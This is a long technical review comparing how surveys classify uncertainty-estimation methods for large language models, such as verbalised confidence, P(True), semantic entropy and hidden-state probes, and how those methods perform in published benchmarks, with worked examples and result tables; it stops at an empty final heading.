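Prompts that ask a model to reason before answering have had modest effects. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, written reasoning slightly reduced ChatGPT's error compared with the plain two-turn request, but the one-turn request without reasoning still did better. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that such a prompt lowered the calibration error of Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA only from 0.35 to 0.31. Both results come from ordinary models given a reasoning prompt, so they may not apply to models trained to reason at length. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning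 Models* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) deal with those models specifically.

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

To train a model to state its confidence, a developer needs a target for each answer, but nobody can observe the true probability that an answer is correct. One solution is to use agreement among repeated answers as the target. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a consistency score from repeated sampling, with GPT-4.1 grouping the open-ended answers by meaning. If eight of ten answers name Dulce, the model learns to state about 80% confidence. After training, users need only one answer, as with a semantic entropy probe.

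Like other measures of agreement, these targets miss consistent errors, so a model that names Urraca every time would learn to state 100% confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues point out that a model's stated confidence can only be as good as the targets it is trained on. Training on agreement can also fail for other reasons. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a negative result for its planned experiment on Gemma 3 4B, and the method worked only with a change made after that experiment.

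*Rewarding Doubt* uses the correctness of the answer instead. The model answers a question and then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a probability p. The reward is:

- log p if the answer is correct
- log(1 − p) if it is wrong.

Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question. Its expected reward, using natural logarithms, is 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p):

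| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.76 |
| 0.99 | −1.39 |

If 70% of the answers are correct, the best policy is to state a probability of 0.7. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), where p is the stated probability, and the same calculation works for any other rate of correct answers. A score is called a *proper scoring rule* if stating the true probability gives the best expected result. Because log 0 is undefined, the program keeps p slightly away from 0 and 1.

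Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. They generated each answer first and rewarded only the confidence, so that the model could not improve its reward by changing its answers. They also measured *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table compares the trained model with the original, including on two sets of questions not used in training.

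| Questions | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, and on CommonsenseQA the calibration error did not improve. The method also reduced overconfidence in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, but the largest model tested had only 9 billion parameters. The method needs questions with checkable answers, so it is easier to apply to trivia than to advice or long explanations.

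On TriviaQA, a probe trained on the model's hidden states had a slightly lower calibration error (0.019) than the model trained with *Rewarding Doubt*, but a worse AUROC (0.82). Users need white-box access to run the probe, but they can read the trained model's confidence from its text.

### When is a method no longer reflexive?

A method is "reflexive" if someone asks for an assessment of an answer and the model that wrote the answer provides it. Several methods meet only one of these conditions.

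*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package of the same name that has a separate category for model judges. The user chooses one or more judges, and each receives the question and the answer. A judge can rate the answer correct or incorrect, with or without "uncertain" as a middle option, or score it on a five-point scale or with any value from 0 to 1. The package returns each judge's score and summaries such as the average and the median.

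The judges can include the model that wrote the answer. Suppose that model gives "Urraca" a score of 0.75, while two other models give it 0 and 0.25. Only the first score is reflexive, so the average of 0.33 combines reflexive and non-reflexive scores. The distinction matters because the other models may have learned the correct name even if the first never produces it. But their scores depend on what they have learned, and a weak judge may reject a correct answer. The term "model judge" describes only the procedure, so a user still needs to know which model did the judging.

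Cross-examination is harder to classify. In the method by Cohen and colleagues (2023), a model acting as examiner questions another about its claim and looks for contradictions in the replies. Kang and colleagues' table of uncertainty methods lists it under both self-checking and output consistency. Elsewhere in their survey, they cite Cohen and colleagues' paper as an example of using a model as a judge, which they present as an alternative to uncertainty quantification. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the verdict is a self-assessment that draws on extra answers when one model plays both parts, and an outside judgment when the examiner is a different model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* avoids this choice by putting methods that use several models in a separate class.

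In the opposite case, a model expresses its own doubt without being asked, for example by writing "It was probably Dulce". Nobody requested the model's confidence, so this does not fit Vashurin and colleagues' definition, but Geng and colleagues include such phrases in linguistic confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) calls them *linguistic verbal uncertainty* and uses a second model to score them. Unlike a judge in *UQLM*, this second model rates how confident the answer sounds, so "It was certainly Urraca" should get a high score even if the second model could identify the name as wrong.

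"Linguistic" can refer to words the model chose from a list on request or to words it used spontaneously. A refusal to answer is another sign of doubt, but researchers have usually studied it separately. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares refusals with hedging words and numerical scores, using short stories followed by a yes-or-no question. The model should express certainty if the story settles the question and doubt if it doesn't.

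P(IK) is also a borderline case. Kadavath and colleagues first tried asking the model, "With what confidence could you answer this question?" Early experiments showed no major gains, so they added a new output to the network and trained it to give the probability directly. The estimate still comes from the model, but the model isn't asked about its confidence, so P(IK) is closer to a probe than to verbalised confidence.

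### Does the model's judgement add anything?

The main argument for reflexive methods is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A model may fail to recall a name but recognise a wrong one beside other candidates. Kadavath and colleagues found some support for this. Overall accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster among the answers the models judged to be true.

There is also evidence that models contain information about their own reliability. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability, each was somewhat better at predicting which questions it could answer than which the other could answer. A general sense of difficulty would not explain this difference. In the *Rewarding Doubt* experiments, the trained model's stated confidence separated right from wrong TriviaQA answers better than sequence probability did (AUROC of 0.86 against 0.78).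 The comparison is somewhat uneven because the trained model had learned from thousands of marked answers, and sequence probability does not require any.

The main objection to these methods is that the same parameters produce both the answer and the judgement. Kang and colleagues warn that self-checking may inherit the model's biases. If a model learned from its training data that Urraca was the mother of Afonso II, it is likely to confirm the name when asked. Consistent with this concern, the error of ChatGPT's one-turn confidence was 0.068 on general trivia but 0.389 on questions that invite common misconceptions.

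A model has trouble judging its own answers even when it holds no false belief. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort smaller models' answers into right and wrong more easily than their own. They suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

These arguments are compatible if the model has useful information but does not express it. A study by Miao and Ungar (2026), described in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, supports this explanation. They found one direction in the hidden state related to calibration and another related to stated confidence. The two were at right angles, so a change in one need not affect the other. Training could connect them, which may be why *Rewarding Doubt* helped so much on familiar questions.

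Training can do less when nothing inside the model distinguishes a false belief from a true one. It can still teach the model which kinds of question it is likely to get wrong, but this may not help with other kinds. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia but only 0.61 on story completion. Adding story completion and other tasks to the training raised the story completion figure to 0.85.

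## Where does the same method fall in different surveys?

Geng and colleagues class P(True) as white-box, but Kang and colleagues class it as black-box. Shorinwa and colleagues discuss it among methods that use token probabilities, while Vashurin and colleagues group it with methods that ask the model to assess itself. Some of these differences are only in wording, but others affect whether a reader can run the method.

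### What the surveys sort by

Liang and colleagues group the seventeen works they compare by research question. One is about what uncertainty is, three about which source produces it, three about when it arises, and ten about how to estimate it. A survey's research question does not always determine how it groups methods. Beigi and colleagues, for example, trace uncertainty to stages of a model's life cycle, but their survey groups methods by type of algorithm, according to Liang and colleagues.

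The table shows the schemes of five works on estimation, followed by Liang and colleagues' own.

| Work | How it sorts methods |
|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | First by access. White-box methods then divide into logits, internal states and semantics, and black-box methods into consistency, linguistic confidence and surrogate models |
| Shorinwa and colleagues | Token-level, self-verbalised, semantic-similarity, mechanistic interpretability |
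| Xia and colleagues | Verbalising, latent information, consistency-based, semantic clustering |
| Vashurin and colleagues | By access and by idea |
| Kang and colleagues | By approach, number of answers, access and training |
| Liang and colleagues | By where the method takes its reading, what varies between readings, and what extra structure it uses |

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal parts produce its output. Shorinwa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely used it to quantify uncertainty, but they include it in their fourth class because they expect it to be useful. That class therefore contains general tools for studying models as well as uncertainty methods.

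Geng and colleagues draw their classes as overlapping circles in a Venn diagram. They place semantic entropy in the overlap between logits and semantics. They place P(True) where all three white-box circles meet, because internal states and semantics influence the probability it uses. That reason is too broad because a model computes every token probability from a hidden state, so plain sequence probability would also belong in an overlap.

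### Eight methods in five schemes

In the table below, "not listed" means the work does not classify the method. Geng and colleagues' survey, for instance, is older than the semantic entropy probe. "Attention-weighted likelihood" refers to Contextualized Sequence Likelihood.

| Method | Geng and colleagues | Shorinwa and colleagues | Vashurin and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
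|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | White-box, logits | Token-level | White-box, information-based | Grey-box, token probability | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | White-box, logits with semantics | Token-level and semantic-similarity | White-box, sample diversity | Grey-box, token probability and output consistency | Meanings |
| P(True) | White-box, logits | Token-level | White-box, reflexive | Black-box, self-checking | Token probabilities |
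| Verbalised confidence | Black-box, linguistic confidence | Self-verbalised | Black-box, reflexive | Black-box, self-checking | Meanings |
| Degree score | Black-box, consistency | Semantic-similarity | Black-box, sample diversity | Black-box, output consistency | Meanings |
| Hidden-state probe | White-box, internal states | Mechanistic interpretability | Not listed | White-box, internal state | Hidden states |
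| Semantic entropy probe | Not listed | Semantic-similarity | Not listed | White-box, internal state | Hidden states |
| Attention-weighted likelihood | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | White-box, internal state | Component updates |

The degree score is the easiest method to place. All five works agree that it compares repeated answers, and the three that label what access a method needs agree that it needs only text. Methods are harder to place when they use one thing to predict another. Shorinwa and colleagues classify the semantic entropy probe by what it predicts, while Kang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues classify it by its input.

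Liang and colleagues say their four points of reading map onto Shorinwa and colleagues' classes. On this mapping, token-level methods read token probabilities, semantic-similarity and self-verbalised methods read meanings, and mechanistic interpretability covers hidden states and component updates. The mapping holds for typical members of each class but fails for the semantic entropy probe and for P(IK), which predicts whether a model can answer a question correctly. Shorinwa and colleagues describe P(IK) under token-level methods, although its estimate comes from a trained output attached to the network. Geng and colleagues classify it under internal states, and Liang and colleagues under hidden states.

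### One signal with three access labels

Papers differ on whether methods based on token probabilities are white-box, grey-box or black-box. Geng et al. and Vashurin et al. classify them as white-box, and Kang et al. classify them as grey-box. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, which tests 80 models, classifies them as black-box.

A scheme that divides methods only into white-box and black-box has to place those that use token probabilities in one group or the other. Token probabilities come from inside the model, which supports the white-box label. But a service can return them with the text without revealing weights or hidden states, which supports the black-box label. The argument for black-box is weaker now that several leading services have stopped returning them. Someone choosing a method would learn more from a label that names the signal,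 such as "needs token probabilities".

Kang and colleagues label P(True) black-box for a different reason. They have a grey-box level for token probabilities, and they describe P(True) as reading the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False", so by their own definitions it is grey-box. The error probably comes from their general account of self-checking, where they write that such methods depend only on the model's judgement, not on token probabilities or internal states. That is true of verbalised confidence. A user who receives only text can't run P(True) as they describe it, and would have to use the version that counts "True" replies.

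*Semantic Density* has the same problem. It scores an answer by its average similarity to M sampled answers, and gives more weight to the more probable samples:

SD = Σ p(yᵢ | x) Kᵢ / Σ p(yᵢ | x)

Here Kᵢ is the similarity between sample i and the answer. Kang and colleagues give this formula but list the method as black-box. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the three Canberra answers had probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, and the two Sydney answers had 0.20 each. If the similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise, "Canberra" has a density of 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. A black-box version could weight the five samples equally, but the result would be 0.60.

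### One name for several methods

Semantic entropy and P(True) each have a version that needs token probabilities and a version that needs only text. If a survey lists only the method's name, its label may be wrong for the version the reader has in mind.

Liang and colleagues divide four of SelfCheckGPT's five versions among three groups. The entailment and prompt versions are in the first group, with methods that compare meanings as links in a network. The BERTScore version is in the second, with those that compare meanings as positions in a space. The n-gram version is in the third, with methods that use token probabilities, because it counts words and so compares wording instead of meaning.

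Shorinwa and colleagues also describe the n-gram version under token-level methods, which they say use white-box measures. But this version needs only text, because it computes token log-probabilities from word counts in the sampled answers, not from the language model. A reader who took "token-level" to mean "needs the model's token probabilities" would rule it out unnecessarily.

### Access during training and during use

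The semantic entropy probe needs multiple answers only during training. Kang and colleagues list it under "multiple" answers, while Liang and colleagues record it as using no repeated sampling. The two surveys differ in the same way on HaloScope.

Liang and colleagues' approach has a drawback too. They describe several ways of training a model to state its confidence, including reinforcement learning and *distillation*, in which a model learns from the output of a larger one. Their scheme gives all of these the same coordinates as asking a model without such training for a percentage, because the user does the same thing in each case. But the training requires changing the model's parameters, which an ordinary customer of a commercial service generally cannot do. A single entry for access or sampling can't describe both preparing a method and using it, so a fuller table would have a column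 for each.

### Hybrid methods

Some methods combine two signals on purpose. *CoCoA* multiplies the doubt suggested by an answer's probability by the doubt suggested by its disagreement with other answers:

U = (1 − p(y | x)) × (1/M) Σ (1 − s(y, yᵢ))

Here s is the similarity between the answer y and sample yᵢ. In the Australia example, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.30 and disagrees with two of the five samples, so its uncertainty is 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. "Sydney" has a probability of 0.20 and disagrees with three, so its uncertainty is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. If every sample agreed with the answer, the uncertainty would be 0 however low the answer's probability was, so CoCoA still misses an error that the model repeats in every sample.

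Kang and colleagues label CoCoA with both token probability and output consistency. Liang and colleagues classify a hybrid method by the earliest point in the computation where it takes a measurement, so they group CoCoA with token probabilities. They say its similarity measure is ROUGE-L, which compares wording, while Kang and colleagues say it compares meaning. Under Liang and colleagues' rules, replacing ROUGE-L with a measure that compares meaning would leave CoCoA in the same group, but it would then estimate uncertainty about meaning instead of wording.

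*BS Detector* combines agreement among answers with the model's judgement of its own answer. It gives each extra answer a score of αsᵢ + (1 − α)rᵢ, where sᵢ is similarity of meaning and rᵢ is 1 only if the two answers are identical. The average of these scores is O. The program then asks the model whether the answer is correct, and converts "correct", "not sure" and "incorrect" into an S of 1, 0.5 or 0. The confidence is:

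C = βO + (1 − β)S

With α and β both set to 0.5, the five samples score 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 against the answer "Canberra", so O is 0.4. "Sydney" also gets 0.4, because its two supporting samples match it exactly. The exact-match term thus offsets Canberra's majority, and the model's assessment of each answer determines which gets the higher confidence. If that assessment is "correct" for "Canberra" and "not sure" for "Sydney", their confidences are 0.70 and 0.45.

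Kang and colleagues give BS Detector two labels, self-checking and output consistency. Shorinwa and colleagues discuss it under semantic similarity, and Liang and colleagues group it with verbalised confidence. Two labels are better because the method's formula combines both parts, and a single label leaves one out. In their overview of studies, Geng and colleagues similarly describe a method by Xiong and colleagues as a hybrid of linguistic confidence and consistency.

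### Borrowing another model's probabilities

If a closed model returns only text, a user can put the same question to an open model such as Llama 2 and use that model's token probabilities instead. Geng and colleagues call the open model a *surrogate model* and classify this method, proposed by Shrivastava and colleagues, as black-box. The method requires no access to the closed model's internals, but it does require token probabilities from the open model, so the access it needs depends on which model is meant.

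The method assumes that the two models are similar enough to use the open model's probabilities in place of the closed model's. If the closed model reliably names Dulce as the mother of Afonso II but the open model has never learned the name, it will give a correct answer a low probability. Geng and colleagues say the assumption needs further testing. They also report that combining a surrogate's probabilities with the closed model's stated confidence gave better estimates on various tasks.

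In a related method, Ahdritz and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of a small model to predict the uncertainty of a larger one. Shorinwa and colleagues classify this as mechanistic interpretability, while Liang and colleagues group it with methods that read hidden states. However, Liang and colleagues define a reading as something taken from the model whose uncertainty is being measured, and the only outside element they allow is a fixed rule for comparing or converting it. Here the hidden states come from the smaller model, so the method doesn't strictly fit any of their four groups.

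Liang and colleagues use "surrogate" differently, for methods that read one point in the computation to estimate uncertainty at another, such as the semantic entropy probe.

### Are Kang and colleagues' axes independent?

Kang and colleagues describe their four axes as "independent". If so, knowing a method's approach should not reveal what access it needs. Counting the 35 methods in their table shows that it does:

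| Approach | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, alone or with output consistency | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Output consistency alone | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-checking, alone or with output consistency | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal state | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The internal-state methods are exactly the white-box methods, and the other approach and access labels also match one to one. The access column therefore adds no information for a reader who already knows a method's approach.

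The remaining axes overlap less. All 11 methods that compare outputs need several answers, but methods based on token probabilities or internal states may need one or several. Seven methods need training, and none of these is black-box. For methods with a single approach, the four axes allow 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations, but the 31 such methods in the table fall into only nine.

Many of the empty combinations are impossible, since examining a hidden state requires access to it. Others are empty because the survey doesn't include the methods that would fit them. *Rewarding Doubt*, for instance, trains a model to state its confidence and then needs only the model's text, so it would be a trained black-box method.

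The perfect match between approach and access also depends on the two doubtful labels. If P(True) were grey-box, the self-checking group would contain both grey-box and black-box methods, and if *Semantic Density* were grey-box, so would the output consistency group. But Kang and colleagues allow a method to have two approaches, so adding "token probability" to both methods would restore the match. Three of the four approaches are partly defined by the signal they use, and that signal determines the access a method needs.

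The axes are independent only in the weaker sense that each describes a different property of a method. The access column is still useful, even though the approach column already contains most of its information. A developer often knows what a service returns before knowing anything about the methods, and can use the access column to rule out methods quickly.

### Do Liang and colleagues' coordinates work better?

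Liang and colleagues give each method three coordinates. The *lens* is where the method takes its reading: component updates, hidden states, token probabilities or meanings. The *variation* is what changes between repeated readings, which can be the answer, the question, the model's parameters or nothing. The *auxiliary structure* is anything else the method needs to control the sampling, transform the readings, turn them into a score or adjust the final score.

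| Method | Lens | What varies | Auxiliary structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | Nothing | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | Nothing | None |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings | Answers | None |
| Degree score | Meanings | Answers | None |
| Verbalised confidence | Meanings | Nothing | None |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states | Nothing | Scoring function |
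| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | Nothing | Scoring function |
| Attention-weighted likelihood | Component updates | Nothing | Scoring function |

Three pairs of methods share all their coordinates, so Liang and colleagues need further labels to separate them. P(True) differs from sequence probability because it is a surrogate for uncertainty about meaning. Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups, while the degree score treats them as a network. One probe is trained on labels for correctness and the other on labels for semantic entropy.

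"None" under auxiliary structure can also be misleading. Liang and colleagues count the classifier that compares answers for semantic entropy as part of the lens, but they count a similar model as auxiliary structure in TokenSAR, which uses it to find the tokens that matter most to the meaning. Both methods require the user to install an extra model.

These coordinates are not statistically independent either. Of the 69 methods that read hidden states or component updates, 66 do not sample repeatedly. This is a habit of researchers, not a logical necessity, since the other three do. INSIDE, for example, compares hidden states across several answers. The lens is also less closely tied to access than Kang and colleagues' approach is, because methods that read meanings may or may not need token probabilities.

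#### Ordering the lenses by information

The main advantage of this scheme is that its categories are ordered, because each step from component updates to meanings can discard information but not add any. Liang and colleagues use this ordering to derive a rule for choosing a lens. If two situations look identical through a lens but differ in what the user wants to know, no method that uses only that lens can tell them apart.

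A developer who wants to know whether a model took the date 1911 from a supplied passage or from its training would have to examine the attention heads' separate updates, because different heads could contribute in the two cases and still add up to the same hidden state. To find out whether repeated answers agree, the developer needs only the distribution over meanings. None of the other method taxonomies offers a rule for matching what to examine to the question.

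A hidden state at one position gives the probabilities of the next token, but a distribution over meanings depends on whole answers. The last step in the ordering, from token probabilities to meanings, therefore requires running the model further, usually many times. The ordering describes what complete readings would contain, so we can infer little from it about a method that reads only one hidden state.

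Liang and colleagues tested the order by training small classifiers to predict whether answers were correct, starting with features of the meanings and adding features from one earlier lens at a time. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

| Features | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
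| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Adding token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Adding hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Adding component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The results mostly improved in the expected order, but the gains were small, especially for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose AUROC on TriviaQA rose only from 0.882 to 0.900. Each feature set includes all the features from the rows above it, so some improvement was likely whichever features were added. The semantic features came from 20 sampled answers as well as the main one, while the others came from a single run. The test shows that adding earlier lenses to the meanings of repeated answers can help a little, but it doesn't show that a hidden state alone works better.

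#### Is stated confidence a reading of meanings?

Liang and colleagues group verbalised confidence with semantic entropy because, they argue, the model converts its belief about an answer into text, so the comparison of meanings happens inside the model. This grouping has some appeal, since "85%" and "85 out of 100" express the same confidence in different words, and a user needs only text to read either.

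The lens is supposed to show a distribution over meanings, but a single confidence number does not. A model can state 85% confidence when its answers split 60 to 40 between Canberra and Sydney. The model also gives this number in response to a separate request, so the probabilities of the original answers do not determine it. For example, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an ownership bias, in which moving an answer to the assistant's message raises the stated confidence without changing the distribution of answers to the original question.

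Verbalised confidence therefore does not belong at the end of the chain from component updates to meanings. Liang and colleagues partly recognise this by giving it its own type, "report", in which the set of possible meanings is implicit. They group P(True) with token probabilities, although it uses almost the same question as verbalised confidence. Vashurin and colleagues keep the two methods together in their reflexive category, and use a separate access column to show that P(True) needs a probability while verbalised confidence needs only text.

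## Do the categories predict which methods work?

The categories only roughly predict which methods work. In published comparisons, methods from the same category often get very different results, and the best method depends on the task, the output length and the model.

### How researchers score the methods

Most comparisons check whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than correct ones. Suppose a model answers five questions and a method gives the answers these scores:

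| Answer | Uncertainty | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Yes |
| B | 0.2 | Yes |
| C | 0.4 | No |
| D | 0.5 | Yes |
| E | 0.9 | No |

To calculate *AUROC*, a researcher compares every correct answer with every wrong one. There are 3 × 2 = 6 such pairs here, and the correct answer has the lower uncertainty in five of them. The exception is D and C, because D is correct but has higher uncertainty than C. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where chance is 0.5.

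The *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR) measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system withholds the most uncertain ones:

| Answers kept | Accuracy with this method | Accuracy with the best possible order | Expected accuracy with a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
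| Average | 0.803 | 0.870 | 0.600 |

PRR = (0.803 − 0.600) / (0.870 − 0.600) ≈ 0.75

PRR is 0 for a random order and negative when a method tends to withhold the better answers.

A confident error lowers PRR sharply because it stays among the kept answers until the end. AUROC and PRR can therefore favour different methods. Kang and colleagues compared eccentricity with SAR, which samples several answers and gives more weight to relevant words and to answers that resemble the others. On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, eccentricity had the higher AUROC (0.809 against 0.804), but SAR had the higher PRR (0.679 against 0.645).

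The average of 0.803 in the table approximates the area under the accuracy–rejection curve (AUARC), which Xia and colleagues use alongside AUROC to evaluate twelve methods. AUARC depends on the model's accuracy as well as the method. If a model is right 95% of the time, even rejecting answers at random gives an AUARC of 0.95. PRR corrects for this by subtracting the score for random rejection.

AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, not on their calibration. Vashurin and colleagues tested ways to convert raw scores into confidence. They preferred *isotonic regression*, which uses answers of known quality to fit a curve that never reverses the order of the scores. For almost every scoring method, it gave better calibration than simple rescaling and left PRR about the same.

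### Short and long outputs

In their 2025 benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues tested the base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, without instruction tuning, on seven datasets: trivia, questions about conversations, the multiple-choice test MMLU, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), news summaries and two sets of translations. For the results below, they measured quality with AlignScore, a model that scores how well two texts agree. The table gives PRR by output length in characters.

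| Method | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Degree score, using entailment | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.12 | −0.48 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

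Sequence probability and perplexity tied for best on the shortest outputs, and sequence probability needs only one run. On the longest outputs, the degree score did more than twice as well as sequence probability. SAR was always close to the best method, so it is a reasonable choice when output lengths vary, provided the user has token probabilities and can generate several samples.

Some of this pattern may be due to the tasks rather than the output lengths. Many of the one- and two-character outputs are probably option letters from MMLU, and a sampling method has little to compare when the samples repeat the same letter. The longer outputs are mainly solutions, summaries and translations.

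Length alone can't explain the decline of sequence probability, because perplexity corrects for length and also fell to 0.26. A more likely reason is that a long text can express the same content in many ways, so its token probabilities reflect choices of wording that have little to do with whether the content is right.

P(True) scored near or below zero at every length. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models were too small to recognise gaps in their knowledge.

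They also tested instruction-tuned versions of both models, along with GPT-4o mini, using only the models' text output. On the trivia and conversation questions, methods that compare repeated answers clearly beat those that ask the model how confident it is. The order reversed on MMLU, where verbalised confidence did best, most consistently with GPT-4o mini. The top three methods on average across all questions and models were the eigenvalue, degree and eccentricity scores, all using an entailment classifier to measure similarity.

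Another test used the methods to score individual claims in biographies of 100 people. Claim-Conditioned Probability, which is designed to exclude uncertainty about wording, performed best in English, Arabic and Russian. In Chinese, it tied with P(True) at an AUROC of 0.61. For English biographies by Mistral 7B, Claim-Conditioned Probability had an AUROC of 0.74, sequence probability 0.65 and pointwise mutual information 0.44. All three are information-based methods, so a developer who chose by category alone could have picked one that did worse than chance.

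### Methods trained on labels

In their October 2025 survey, Kang and colleagues tested 16 methods with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and FactScore-Bio, a set of biographical questions with long answers. The table gives AUROC for seven of the methods. GPT-4o mini does not provide the hidden states or attention weights that two of them need.

| Method | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: biographies | GPT: TriviaQA | GPT: GSM8K | GPT: biographies |
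|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS (trained on labels) | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 | 0.852 | 0.840 | 0.640 |
| SAPLMA (trained on labels) | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 | – | – | – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| Eccentricity | 0.809 | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.754 | 0.671 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.658 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
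| Attention scores | 0.523 | 0.503 | 0.644 | – | – | – |

With Llama, the two trained methods, LARS and SAPLMA, scored highest on both sets of short questions. They need different access to the model, since LARS uses token probabilities and SAPLMA uses hidden states, but both learn from labelled answers. The attention-based method needs white-box access, as SAPLMA does, but it isn't trained on labelled answers, and it scored close to chance on the short questions.

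The advantage of training disappeared on the biographies. All 15 methods tested there with Llama scored between 0.636 and 0.698, and verbalised confidence was the best for both models. One possible reason is that what a method learns from short answers does not transfer well to claims in a long text.

Changing the model had a large effect on some methods. When GPT-4o mini replaced Llama, the AUROC of P(True) on GSM8K rose from 0.654 to 0.833. GPT-4o mini may have been better at checking arithmetic, but it was not better at judging its own answers on every task, since P(True) rose much less on TriviaQA and fell slightly on the biographies. The best result on GSM8K with GPT-4o mini was 0.933, from Multi-LLM Collab, which consults other language models and scored only 0.689 with Llama.

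### The same method on different models

Ou and colleagues (June 2026) tested 21 methods on five models: two sizes each of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The tasks came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The researchers ranked 16 of the methods by average performance on seven measures, using answers that the Qwen and Llama models gave without written reasoning. The degree and eigenvalue scores came first, followed by sequence probability.

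That average hides large differences between models. Here is the AUROC for four methods on TriviaQA:

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree score | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.577 | 0.731 | 0.604 | 0.518 |

The degree score was far ahead of the other three with both Llama models, but P(True) and sequence probability beat it with Qwen3 4B. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.858 with Qwen3 4B and 0.487 with Llama 3.2 3B, a gap too large to be explained by the small difference in model size. Ou and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models are better at reflecting on their own output. They also report that self-assessment methods improved with model size within each family when averaged over the three tasks, although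 on TriviaQA these methods did worse with the larger Llama model.

The conclusion that the degree and eigenvalue scores "consistently outperform" other methods is too strong. Ou and colleagues compared seven methods that need only text, using DeepSeek-V3. On GSM8K, BS Detector, which combines agreement between answers with the model's judgement, had an AUROC of 0.810, against 0.685 for the degree score. On HumanEval, the degree score had an AUROC of 0.415, which is worse than chance. An entailment classifier is probably unreliable for deciding whether two programs do the same thing.

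The overall ranking also has problems. Two of its seven measures, AUARC and the area under the risk–coverage curve, add up to 1 for every method, so the average counts one result twice. Some calibration figures look inconsistent. For the eigenvalue score on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B, the calibration error is 0.381 and the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.070. If both came from the same confidence values, the calibration error could not exceed the square root of the Brier score, which is about 0.26. The AUROC results are therefore safer evidence than the overall ranks.

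#### Written reasoning

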